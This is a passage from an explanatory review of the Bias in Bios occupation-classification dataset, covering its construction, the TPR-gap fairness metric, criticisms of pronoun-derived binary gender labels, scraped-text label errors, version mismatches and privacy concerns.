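# Criticisms of the Bias in Bios dataset: binary gender labels, data quality and what its results show

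## How Bias in Bios was built and why researchers use it

Bias in Bios is a dataset of 397,340 short English biographies from public web pages. Each is labeled with the person's occupation (one of 28) and gender (male or female). Researchers use it to check whether a program that guesses occupations from text does so equally well for women and men. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues introduced it in *Bias in Bios* (2019), a paper presented at a computer science conference on fairness. The dataset has since become a standard test for methods that remove gender information from language models. Critics object to its pronoun-based gender labels, the quality of the scraped text, and how much people conclude from a single score.

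The authors had online recruiting in mind. Much of what people publish about their work is free text on their own websites, so a recruiter looking for surgeons has to read those pages to identify them. Software can do this instead, but if it recognises male surgeons more readily than female ones, women miss out on job leads even if nobody intended it.

### The biographies and the task

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from 2014 to 2018 for lines that open with a name and a job title, a pattern that lets some errors through. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged variants (an economics professor counts as a professor) and dropped likely duplicates. They inferred gender from pronouns, since people usually write such biographies in the third person. They conceded that a binary label "erases people who do not fit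 within its assumptions".

The occupations lean towards the professions and the arts:

- **Health:** physician, surgeon, nurse, dentist, chiropractor, dietitian, psychologist
- **Arts and media:** photographer, journalist, filmmaker, painter, poet, composer, comedian, model, DJ, rapper
- **Teaching and training:** professor, teacher, yoga teacher, personal trainer
- **Law, business and the rest:** attorney, paralegal, accountant, architect, interior designer, software engineer, pastor

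The occupations differ enormously in size, with 118,400 professors, almost 30% of the whole, but only 1,406 rappers. The overall split between men and women is fairly even. In LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a slightly smaller copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 53.9% of the labels are male and 46.1% female. Most individual occupations are uneven. More than nine in ten nurses are women and about nine in ten rappers are men, though journalists and physicians are split almost evenly.

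The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography after removing the first sentence, which names the occupation. In the paper's example, the biography of an invented Nancy Lee opens by calling her a registered nurse. The classifier sees only the rest, which says that she graduated from Lehigh University in 1998 and has experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. From this it should predict "nurse" rather than, say, "surgeon" or "dietitian". Microsoft's code for rebuilding the dataset records the length of every first sentence so that everyone removes the same text. The biographies are short, with a median of 72 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and a maximum of 194.

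De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% of the biographies for training (258,370), 10% for validation (39,635) and 25% for testing (99,335), with the same mix of occupations in each part. They made the test set large because some occupations have so few women, or so few men, that a small one would include almost none of them.

### The TPR gap, worked through for surgeons

Overall accuracy would hide the problem the authors were after, because a classifier can do well on average and still miss most of the women in one occupation. They therefore used the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places in it. They computed it separately for each gender and took the difference:

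TPR(gender, occupation) = P(predicted occupation is correct | gender, true occupation)

TPR gap(occupation) = TPR(women, occupation) − TPR(men, occupation)

A negative gap for surgeons means that the classifier correctly identifies a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons. The measure covers only actual surgeons, so a shortage of women in the profession does not produce a gap by itself.

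In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons are women. The paper's simplest classifier, which uses the words in a biography but ignores their order, correctly identified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. In a group of 10,000 surgeons with the same proportions, it would find about 796 of the 1,460 women and 6,063 of the 8,540 men. A recruiter working from its output would therefore see 6,859 surgeons, of whom 11.6% were women, compared with 14.6% of the full group.

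This is why the authors chose the measure. They use Bayes' theorem to prove that if the minority gender in an occupation also has the lower TPR, its share of the correctly identified people is smaller than its share of the occupation. The ratio of women to men among those correctly identified is the occupation's ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two TPRs, here 54.5 to 71, or about 0.77, so equal TPRs would leave it unchanged.

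Surgeons fit a pattern across the 28 occupations, in which the gap in favour of women rose with the proportion of women in the occupation, with a correlation of 0.85 for this classifier. The classifier tended to do better on men in male-dominated occupations and on women in female-dominated ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this to the idea from political philosophy that people have a duty not to act in ways that build on an earlier injustice and make it worse. They state that this argument applies only if the existing imbalance comes from past discrimination.

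They also simulated what happens when each classifier's candidate pool contains only the people the previous one correctly identified. The minority kept shrinking over ten rounds. Real labour markets are more complicated, and the simulation assumes that the gap grows linearly with the imbalance. It still shows the direction of the effect clearly, but gives little indication of its speed.

### What remained after scrubbing

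An obvious remedy is to delete the words that reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues called this scrubbing. They removed each person's first name and the words *he*, *she*, *his*, *her*, *him*, *hers*, *himself*, *herself*, *mr*, *mrs* and *ms*, then retrained their classifiers.

Those words did affect the original classifiers. Some predictions changed when the researchers removed the first name from a biography, swapped the gendered words for their opposites and changed nothing else. Of the female rappers whom the simplest classifier got right only after the swap, it had first labelled 14.7% as models. The table gives the share of all predictions that changed for three kinds of classifier. It also gives the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women, before and after scrubbing. The word-embedding classifier averages lists of numbers that represent word meanings,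 and the recurrent network processes the words in sequence.

| Classifier | Predictions changed by the swap | Correlation, original text | Correlation, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word occurrence | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Scrubbing narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged. But the correlations stayed above 0.7, and the gap was still very large for some occupations.

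*What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by much of the same team, measured how much scrubbing helped. It combined the 28 gaps into one number, the RMS gap, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, which the researchers most wanted to reduce. In their classifier, scrubbing cut the RMS gap from 0.173 to 0.111, a little over a third, while the average TPR across occupations barely changed (0.788 to 0.785). The largest gap in any single occupation was still 38.5 points, down from 51.

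De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the scrubbed text still contained gender information by training a second set of classifiers to predict gender from it. Because some occupations are mostly one gender, a classifier could often be right just by recognising the occupation, for example by predicting "woman" for every nurse. To prevent this, they took the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender and drew 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each, 42,000 people in all. On test data balanced in the same way, where random guessing would score 50%, the word-occurrence classifier predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%. A fairly weak gender signal therefore remained after the obvious markers were removed.

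Some of the gender information left after scrubbing is in words that were not on the deletion list. The network that predicted gender relied most on *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*. The occupation classifier gave *women* more weight after scrubbing than before, which suggests that it was using the word in place of the missing pronouns. A longer deletion list would not solve this, because many ordinary words correlate with gender to some degree. The authors suggest that the remaining differences may arise because men and women describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of the same occupation. The second explanation complicates the goal of reducing the gap to zero, because a specialism is also legitimate evidence about someone's job.

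### The case for using it

The clearest argument for datasets like Bias in Bios comes from *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), a paper that is mostly critical. It reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias in language technology and found that a third of them measured bias only inside the model, for instance by checking whether its internal map of meanings places male names closer than female names to career words. Such measurements don't show how the bias affects people, and earlier work had found that one popular measure of this kind did not track bias in actual tasks. A TPR gap is easier to interpret. Orgad and Belinkov point out that in a system that filters CVs, a gap in favour of men means that qualified women get passed over.

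*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) gives the same reason for choosing the task in more practical terms, noting that job recommendation already relies on predicting jobs from LinkedIn biographies. A recruiter would recognise the harm, although guessing someone's present occupation is different from deciding whether to hire them, and Bias in Bios contains no hiring decisions.

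Many bias tests use templates, which are stock sentences with a blank for a name or an occupation. Orgad and Belinkov cite research in which the choice of template changed the results considerably, with little agreement between templates. Bias in Bios instead uses biographies that people wrote for their own purposes, with whatever gender imbalance each occupation had in the web data. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) chose it for this reason in *Null It Out*, which tested a method for erasing gender from a model's internal representations. They tried the method first on word embeddings, then on tweets whose proportions they had fixed by hand, and then on the biographies as a test "in the wild".

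The most useful feature of Bias in Bios may be that it labels every person with both an occupation and a gender. Researchers can use these labels to compute the TPR gap and many other bias metrics. Orgad and Belinkov list fourteen kinds of bias metric, and thirteen work on Bias in Bios, though three of those require adding a counterpart of the other gender for each biography. WinoBias and Winogender, two sets of constructed sentences about who a pronoun refers to, support just as many kinds but lack natural text. Few datasets combine natural text with support for so many metrics, and Orgad and Belinkov ask for more that do.

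The dataset's large size is also useful. *Are fairness metric scores enough* could train 200 separate classifiers for its comparison of fairness metrics. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) cut the data down to the same number of biographies for every occupation and still had 27,752, enough to study what happens when a small language model trains repeatedly on its own output. Some groups are small, however. A quarter of the 1,406 rappers is about 350, and by the gender shares that Proskurina and colleagues report, only about 35 of those are women. Classifying one more or one fewer of them correctly changes the TPR for female rappers by almost three percentage points.

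### The scores, then and now

De-Arteaga and colleagues showed their accuracies only in a bar chart. Ravfogel and colleagues reran the task a year later and reported an accuracy of 78.2% for word occurrence, with an RMS gap of 0.203, and 78.1% for word embeddings, with a gap of 0.184. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 80.9%, also with a gap of 0.184. A program that always answered "professor" would have an accuracy of about 30%.

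These are older results for trained classifiers, and newer results are not directly comparable. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen small open language models on the 28-way task without training them on the biographies. Accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 74.6%, and two of the models did worse than always answering "professor" would. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.1 reached 72.4% accuracy on a reduced version of the dataset. Its RMS gap before debiasing was 28.5 points, well above the 2020 figures.

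That isn't good evidence that gender bias has grown, because Proskurina and colleagues used an easier task. They offered the model only two occupations, the right one and a related alternative. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest current models, scored 83.4% on this task, with an RMS gap of 10.3 points. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 47.1% when Kher and colleagues tested it on the full list of 28 occupations.

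## The objection to gender labels taken from "he" and "she"

Every TPR gap compares biographies labelled female with biographies labelled male, so interpreting the gaps depends on what those labels mean. Nobody asked the people in Bias in Bios about their gender. Microsoft's code gives each biography a gender field, which the documentation describes as "binary for simplicity, determined from the pronouns". Neither value fits someone whose biography uses "they" throughout.

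Critics object that a pronoun does not always indicate a person's gender, so the label can be wrong. They also object that both the dataset and research built on such data leave out nonbinary people, whose gender is not exclusively man or woman.

### What a pronoun does and doesn't establish

The label "female" merges the pronoun in the text with gender identity, which is how a person understands their own gender, and gender expression, which is how they present it to others. In a biography, a person might express gender by mentioning a husband or a women's college. *Social Norm Bias* (2021), which Cheng and Mackey wrote with De-Arteaga and another of the dataset's creators, distinguishes identity from expression and warns that using pronouns as a stand-in for gender reinforces rigid categories.

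Pronouns often don't match gender expression. Classifiers predicted the label correctly from scrubbed biographies only about two-thirds of the time, so a program can't easily distinguish many "she" biographies from "he" biographies.

Some nonbinary people use "he" or "she". Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 nonbinary people for *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*. Sixteen used "they", five used "she", three used "he", and six used more than one set of pronouns. Dev and colleagues add that some nonbinary people accept "she" at work and use "they" elsewhere, which matters because Bias in Bios contains mostly professional biographies. The survey was small, all the respondents knew about AI, and 17 of the 19 were white, so it can't be used to estimate how many "she" biographies describe nonbinary people. But even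 a few such cases show that "she" or "he" doesn't establish a binary identity.

Newer pronouns don't establish a person's gender either. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023), which tests whether language models use people's stated pronouns, points out that someone who uses "xe", for example, may still identify as a man or a woman.

The resulting error in the published scores is probably small. Suppose that 2% of the surgeons with "she" biographies were nonbinary, and that a classifier recognised them 20 percentage points less often than it recognised the women. The TPR for the whole "she" group would be only 0.4 points lower than the TPR for the women alone, which would barely affect the 16.5-point gap between female and male surgeons. A classifier could therefore perform far worse on nonbinary surgeons than on everyone else without visibly changing the score.

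### Whether the gender is self-identified

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe their labels as "(likely) self-identified binary gender", reasoning that the person who writes a biography is usually its subject or someone who knows the subject. Later in the paper, they write that they "cannot be sure" the subjects wrote the biographies. They say this while discussing research on how other people portray men and women, including a study of media coverage of members of Congress.

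If a colleague wrote the biography, "likely" is reasonable, since colleagues usually know which pronoun a person uses. The word is harder to defend for a directory entry written by a stranger, who may have guessed the pronoun from a first name. People who wrote their own biographies chose a pronoun for a professional web page, which is not quite the same as stating their gender, so "likely self-chosen pronoun" would be a safer description.

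The researchers admit that a binary label erases some people, but their method still compares only two groups. Their discussion of future work mentions race and socioeconomic status but not nonbinary people.

### An attempt to add nonbinary biographies

Cheng and Mackey tried to add biographies that use pronouns such as "they", "xe" and "hir", searching for the same name-and-job-title pattern as the original dataset. Because "they" often refers to several people, Cheng and Mackey read a sample of 2,000 "they" texts by hand to find the ones about an individual. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 usable biographies, with 21, compared with 10,677 professors whose biographies use "she".

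They then tested for social norm bias by checking whether the occupation classifiers were more confident that someone was a professor when the rest of the text resembled a typical "she" biography. Across several classifiers, the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.36 for the 21 nonbinary biographies, and between −0.02 and 0.11 for the "she" biographies.

The measured effect is much stronger for the nonbinary group, but the result supports no conclusion either way. The p-values were above 0.1, so if there were no real relationship, chance would produce correlations this strong more than one time in ten. With 21 biographies, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.43 to pass the usual 5% threshold, whereas with about 45, a correlation of 0.3 would have been enough. Cheng and Mackey say the small sample makes the result hard to analyse.

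Part of the difficulty is that nonbinary pronouns are rare in written text. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021 and found over 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and 4.9 million of "they", but only 4,500 of "xe" and 7,400 of "ze". These counts overstate nonbinary usage, because "xe" was mostly the name of an organisation, "ze" was mostly a Polish word, and a large share of the uses of "they" were plural. Hossain and colleagues found a similar shortage in C4, a large collection of web text, where masculine pronouns were 220 times as common as "xe" and its other forms.

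The search method causes the rest of the difficulty. It finds people by their pronouns, so it misses every nonbinary person whose biography uses "she" or "he". It also requires a line that opens with two capitalised words, but Dev and colleagues note that nonbinary people often choose names with unusual spellings or only a single letter. And because "they" is ambiguous, someone has to read each text. The 21 biographies are therefore a poor guide to how many nonbinary professors have biographies online, but they do show that a pattern designed to collect hundreds of thousands of "she" and "he" biographies automatically won't do the same for nonbinary people.

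Researchers have collected such text in other ways. Dev and colleagues drew on the Non-Binary Wiki, but criticise it for consisting mostly of short biographies and leaning towards Western cultures. Short biographies would be an advantage for an occupation dataset. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) praises another project, on linking pronouns to the people they refer to. Its researchers asked authors for permission and worked with trans communities to build a dataset. This is slower than scraping, but it lets people describe their own gender.

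### How common the binary setting is

The way Bias in Bios labels gender is common. Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers on gender bias in language technology and recorded how each defined gender and what evidence of gender it used, such as pronouns, names or word lists. They collected 126 of the papers in 2020 and drew a random sample of 50 more in 2021. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from ten years of four leading venues, of which 151 studied gender.

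| Review | Papers on gender | Papers that treat gender as binary |
|---|---|---|
| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 | 118 (94%) |
| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 | 41 (82%) |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 | 138 (91%) |

The reviews selected their papers differently, so the last row doesn't show that the field got worse. The clearer change is that more researchers acknowledge the problem. This seems to have become normal without much change in practice. Devinney and colleagues found that about a fifth of the papers in their first round, and a third in their second, acknowledged that gender is not binary but used a binary method anyway. Of Ghosh and Wilson's 138 binary papers, 114 listed their binary treatment of gender as a limitation.

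Many researchers say they use two gender labels because of the available data. Ghosh and Wilson quote one team that did so "because of the limitation of the existing benchmarks". Devinney and colleagues quote another that wanted to match existing datasets and said this was not a rejection of nonbinary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that it clearly is, whatever the reason. The excuse is partly reasonable for researchers who need to compare a new method with published scores. It also explains how one decision in 2019 could affect so much later work, since every paper that uses Bias in Bios as a standard test inherits its two labels.

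Researchers who create new data are not bound by an older benchmark's labels, but they may still need binary ones. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had a language model write stories about invented workers. They used two genders so that they could compare the results with US labour statistics, which have only two. They also decided against identifying gender by counting pronouns, because 15.9% of the stories in which they had specified the worker's gender were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns.

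Dev and colleagues asked their survey respondents to try three language tools, one for finding names in text, one for linking pronouns to people and one for translation. For each tool, more than 84% could think of ways it might harm nonbinary people. One example was CV-scanning software that rejects an application because it doesn't recognise the applicant's name. That is close to the harm that Bias in Bios was meant to study, but comparing "she" with "he" would not detect it.

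Results for women can't simply be assumed to apply to nonbinary people either. Dev and colleagues measured how strongly BERT, a language model from 2018, associated pronouns with occupations. The average probability of "he" fell from 0.58 for stereotypically male jobs to 0.18 for stereotypically female ones, while "she" rose from 0.16 to 0.42. The probability of "they" barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.11. A newer model might behave differently.

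### Renaming the label

The simplest reply is to make a narrower claim, about pronouns rather than gender. Cheng and Mackey divide the dataset into "she" biographies and "he" biographies, and Devinney and colleagues likewise advise researchers who study particular words to name the pronouns rather than turn them into categories of people. The surgeon result is then that the classifier recognised a smaller share of surgeons with "she" biographies than of those with "he" biographies, which is accurate whatever the surgeons' identities.

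For some purposes, the pronoun is a better variable than gender identity, because a classifier uses only the text. If it labels surgeons correctly less often when their biographies say "she", a nonbinary surgeon who uses that pronoun is affected along with the women. This argument is strongest for unscrubbed biographies, where swapping the gendered words alone changed some predictions. Once scrubbing has removed the pronouns, any remaining gap must come from other differences in the text.

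Even if the labels are renamed, anyone who wants to say that the classifier disadvantages women has to infer gender from pronouns. Cheng and Mackey themselves sometimes write about "women" when they explain the harm. That inference is reasonable, since most people whose biographies use "she" are presumably women. Devinney and colleagues, despite their criticism, call pronouns "one of the better proxies for gender" in English, particularly when researchers include more than "he" and "she".

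A binary measure can therefore detect a real harm to women, and the gap among surgeons is just as serious even though the dataset omits other people. But this reply only justifies findings of bias. If a method closes the gap between "she" and "he" biographies, researchers still don't know how it affects people whose biographies use "they". Renaming the label doesn't change this, because the dataset still omits them.

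### Why newer pronoun tests don't fill the gap

Two 2025 benchmarks cover nonbinary pronouns, but they don't measure the same thing as Bias in Bios. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) ran seven tests on 22 language models, using 11 sets of pronouns. Their occupation test gives a model sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" and records the pronouns in its continuations. It covers 80 jobs, half male-dominated and half female-dominated, and scores the model by how evenly it uses the sets of pronouns. The test excludes "they" because models produce it so often that it would distort the results.

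A model that used "he" and "she" equally often, and no other pronouns, would score only about 0.6 out of 1, because the test rewards using "xe" as often as "he". The test also measures which pronouns a model chooses for a given job, whereas the task in Bias in Bios is to predict a person's job from their biography. A model could score perfectly on the test and still fail to identify a nonbinary surgeon's job from their biography.

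Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, updated the MISGENDERED test for newer models. They found clear improvements with "he", "she" and "they", but inconsistent results with newer pronouns. Their benchmark also uses constructed sentences rather than real biographies. One of its new tasks repeats the mistake that critics find in Bias in Bios, which is to treat a pronoun as proof of identity. The model is given a sentence about someone called Alex that uses "xe" and must choose between male, female and non-binary, with only "non-binary" counted as correct. Hossain and colleagues had explicitly warned against inferring identity from pronouns in the original test.

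In a part of their work that is more useful here, Shan and colleagues rewrote 100 mathematics problems with all 11 sets of pronouns and checked whether a model's accuracy changed. Researchers could do the same with Bias in Bios by replacing "she" or "he" with "they" or "xe" and measuring how often the predicted occupation changes. This would extend the original swap test and show whether a classifier penalises the pronouns themselves. Measuring how well it predicts nonbinary people's occupations would still require real biographies of them, written by themselves or others.

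## The objections to the scraped text: wrong labels, skewed coverage and privacy

The other label in Bias in Bios, the occupation, depends on a single sentence pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues used a program to find and label the biographies, and their paper reports no check by hand. This automated method made a dataset of nearly 400,000 people possible, but it also led to most of the objections to the text.

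### From web page to label

The program looked for lines that began with two capitalised words, which it treated as a name, followed by "is a" or "is an", an optional modifier and a job title. For example, "Jane Smith is an economics professor" would match. The titles came from the official US classification of occupations, and a count in a small part of Common Crawl determined which 28 to use.

As the paper describes it, the pattern also matches "is a retired surgeon", "is a former model" and "is a role model", and the paper mentions no filter for such phrases. Someone who changed careers could be labelled with their old job while the rest of the text describes the new one.

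A filter could catch retired surgeons, but it wouldn't help with people who have two jobs at once. A poet who teaches at a university is labeled with whichever title the biography gives first. Merging titles adds to the overlap between labels, because "professor" covers every subject, and a professor of surgery is probably a surgeon too.

This affects how to read the classifier's mistakes. The word-occurrence classifier identified some female surgeons correctly only after the researchers swapped the gendered words. It had first labelled 4.8% of these women as professors and 3.8% as physicians. Surgeons are physicians, and some are professors, so those answers were not exactly false. They are still evidence of bias, because changing the gendered words changed the answer, and a recruiter searching for surgeons would have missed these women.

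*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset of websites' "about" pages from 24 newer Common Crawl archives, allows a page to have several roles instead of a single label. Its software looks for roles that people claim for themselves, as in "I am a dancer", and records where each one appears.

Removing the first sentence is meant to hide the person's occupation from the classifier, but some biographies repeat the job title later. In coastalcph's *medical-bios*, a set of 10,000 entries from Bias in Bios covering five medical occupations, the sample entry still describes a man as a "practicing Dentist". The program can also cut the text in the wrong place. In one redistributed copy, a software engineer's text starts with "Louis.", apparently because the program treated the full stop in "St. Louis" as the end of a sentence.

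The last step removed duplicates, defined as entries with the same first name, last name and occupation and no conflict between middle names. Two attorneys who share a common name could be treated as one person, and one of them removed. Someone with one page as a poet and another as a professor stays in the dataset twice. Because the rule compares names rather than text, it also can't remove identical text about different people.

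Professional directories produce templated text. In redistributed copies of the dataset, some nurse entries are near-identical listings that differ in little more than the name, dates, employer and phone number, and they still contain the job title in capitals. Listings for physicians often give insurers and patients' star ratings instead. A classifier can learn these templates from the training data and recognise them in the test data without learning much about how people describe their work.

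Templates can also distort the gap. Suppose listings make up 40% of the women's entries in an occupation but only 20% of the men's. If the classifier gets every listing right and 70% of the other biographies, whatever the person's gender, the TPR is 82% for women and 76% for men. This six-point gap appears even though the classifier does equally well on women and men with the same kind of text. If listings were equally common for both, they would instead shrink any real gap.

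### How many labels are wrong

There appears to be no published audit of the occupation labels, so their error rate is unknown. For *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of the models behind search systems, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues labelled 20 random entries by hand and agreed with the dataset every time. This makes very frequent errors unlikely, but even if 14% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) reports 93% accuracy in a check of more than 200 biographies, but the check was of a label the researchers had added themselves, for whether the person's country is wealthy.

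Even without a rate, it is possible to work out how bad the errors would have to be. Take the 16.5-point gap between female and male surgeons (54.5% against 71%). Suppose that some of the people labelled as surgeons have another job, and that the classifier never calls those people surgeons. The gap among the real surgeons then depends on how the errors are distributed:

| Women wrongly labelled as surgeons | Men wrongly labelled as surgeons | Gap among real surgeons |
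|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18.3 points |
| 15% | 5% | 10.6 points |
| 23% | 0% | about zero |

Wrong labels that affect both genders equally make the bias look smaller than it is. For wrong labels to account for the whole gap, almost a quarter of the women labelled as surgeons would have to be something else, while every man was labelled correctly. That seems very unlikely, but wrong labels could plausibly change the size of the gap by a few points.

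### Who has a biography online

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect every biography on the internet, and that people with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole. They write that neither fact is "likely to undermine our findings".

The dataset's mix of occupations differs greatly from that of the US workforce. Professors, physicians, attorneys and photographers make up more than half of the entries in LabHC's copy, and none of the 28 occupations is in the trades, transport, retail or cleaning. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 43.6% of American workers in 2025 were in management, professional and related occupations, the group that includes nearly all 28. The dataset therefore omits most of the jobs that the other 56.4% do. Within that group, management, business and financial jobs account for 19% of US employment, but accountant is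 the only one of these jobs in the dataset.

The dataset's overall gender balance is close to that of the US workforce. In LabHC's copy, 46.1% of the labels are female, and women were 47.1% of US workers in 2025, as calculated from employment figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* and its companion tables. The match varies by occupation. In the training data that *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) describes, women are 90.8% of nurses and 15.8% of software engineers. These shares are fairly close to those in the US workforce, where in recent years women have been nearly nine in ten registered nurses and about one in five software developers. But women are only 36.7% of accountants in the training data, while they are more than half of American accountants and auditors. One possible reason is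 that accounting firms publish biographies of their partners but not of their junior staff.

Accountants complicate the finding that classifiers make existing gender imbalances worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured each occupation's imbalance within the dataset, where women are a minority of accountants. A classifier that misses female accountants therefore counts as disadvantaging a minority, although women are the majority of accountants in the US workforce. The best defence of this measure is that recruiters who search the web find people with online biographies, so the dataset's shares are the relevant ones for that purpose.

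The dataset is also limited to English, as are most datasets for testing fairness in language models, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) partly addressed this limit by using the same procedure to collect biographies in other languages, searching for both the masculine and feminine forms of job titles where a language has them. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) lists these languages as French, Spanish and German and notes that no biographies were available in others. The English biographies were the most evenly split between men and women.

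Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, wanted to test debiasing methods for Hindi, Bengali and Telugu but found no suitable biographies in Common Crawl, so they ran English ones through Google Translate. The translations still describe people from the English-language web, and a translation error could look like a fault in the model being tested. Even with Bengali biographies, reading gender from pronouns wouldn't have worked, because Bengali uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

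The paper's claim about coverage holds up well for the existence of gaps. If deleting names and pronouns fails to equalize results in one large body of realistic text, then it doesn't guarantee equal results, even if that text includes no electricians. The claim is much weaker for the size of the gaps, which depends on which occupations are included and who in them has a biography. The correlation of 0.85 between an occupation's gap and its share of women may not extend to electricians or cleaners. Zhang and colleagues add that natural text may already contain social biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a measured bias comes from the model or from the data.

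### Copies of different sizes

Researchers have rebuilt and shared the dataset several times, and the versions do not match:

| Version | Biographies |
|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 397,340 |
| *Null It Out* | 393,423 |
| LabHC's copy on Hugging Face | 396,189 |

LabHC describes its copy as the version from *Null It Out*, slightly smaller than the original because 5,557 biographies were unavailable. But the copy's three parts total 396,189 biographies, only 1,151 fewer than the original. The figure of 5,557 comes from *Null It Out*, which gives the original size as 399,000. Subtracting 5,557 from 399,000 gives roughly that paper's own total, not LabHC's.

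Both versions are in use. The counts in *Balancing the Scales* (2024) add up to 393,423, while those in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* match LabHC's training data of 257,478 biographies. *Fair Enough* (2023) used the scripts from *Null It Out* and ended up with about 396,000. The smallest version has 1,407 rappers and the original has 1,406, so it isn't just the original with some entries missing. Differences of 1% or less won't overturn a broad conclusion, but they make it harder to reproduce a score exactly or to compare methods that differ by a fraction of a point.

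### Public pages and private people

Microsoft released only the code for rebuilding the dataset, not the biographies themselves. Microsoft estimates that running the code takes about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, lists this kind of release among the ways to protect the people in a dataset, but warns that it "will not deter motivated actors". Anyone who runs the code gets the full biographies as well as the scrubbed ones.

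LabHC's copy removes the delay, because a single line of code downloads the biographies. The first sentence of each biography is missing, but the rest can still contain names, phone numbers and email addresses. Deleting those would help, though a graduation year, an employer and a book title may together still identify someone.

LabHC lists the copy under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, and links to Microsoft's repository as the source. But that repository contains code, and Microsoft did not write the biographies. The coastalcph group put a non-commercial licence on text from the same source. A copyright licence also doesn't show that the people described have agreed to anything. The survey cites Creative Commons, which accepts that its own licences are not suited to protecting privacy.

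The usual reply is that the pages were already public. This is reasonable for a surgeon who posts a professional biography for strangers to read, but less convincing for a nurse whose phone number appears in a directory listing she may never have seen. Even the surgeon published the page for patients and colleagues, which is different from agreeing to appear in a research dataset indefinitely. The survey makes a similar argument about Pokec, a Slovak social network whose profiles were public by default. Researchers collected them, but having a public profile is not clearly consent to being in a published dataset for years.

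The survey also argues that people should be able to withdraw consent. Someone can delete their own web page but not other people's copies of it. LabHC's description of the dataset mentions no way to request removal, and deleting an entry there would not remove it from derived datasets such as *medical-bios*. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs, after complaints about privacy, but the photographs continued to circulate through file sharing and in datasets that other researchers had built from them.

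Such text can be shared more carefully, as *AboutMe* is. Users must give their contact details and accept a licence before downloading it. Lucy and colleagues ask them to publish only aggregate results, paraphrase any examples and keep personal information out of generative models. This process sets terms and records who accepted them. But access is automatic once a user agrees, so nobody is screened, and the process doesn't obtain consent from the people described.

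Bansal and colleagues anonymised their biographies and decided not to release the original versions because, they said, anyone could already download the text from Common Crawl. Public availability is usually offered as a reply to privacy objections, but it also means there is less need for another copy with the names left in.

Removing names and contact details from the ready-made copies would probably make little difference to most researchers, since scrubbing first names and gendered words barely affected accuracy in the original experiments. It would be a problem for methods that need the names, such as the one by Romanov and colleagues, which used them during training to reduce bias without needing gender labels. On the unscrubbed biographies, however, that method lowered the RMS gap only from 0.173 to 0.165.

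## What the TPR gap misses and what one dataset cannot show

Even if every label in Bias in Bios were correct, researchers would still have to choose how to measure bias from a classifier's predictions. Most report the TPR gap for each occupation or combine the 28 gaps into the RMS gap.

The RMS gap squares each occupation's gap, which removes the sign, so it doesn't show whether women or men were at a disadvantage. It also doesn't show how the gaps are spread across occupations. An RMS gap of 4 points could mean a 4-point gap in every occupation, or a 21-point gap in one and none in the other 27. Every occupation counts equally, so rappers affect the score as much as professors, who are 84 times as numerous.

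### Differences among women

The TPR gap compares women as a group with men as a group, so it can't detect a classifier that favours some women over others. Cheng and Mackey looked for one such pattern, social norm bias. In every occupation, they checked whether the classifier was more confident about "she" biographies that resembled typical "she" text. They then correlated the results with the share of women in each occupation. A correlation near 1 means the more male-dominated an occupation is, the more the classifier favours women whose biographies read like men's.

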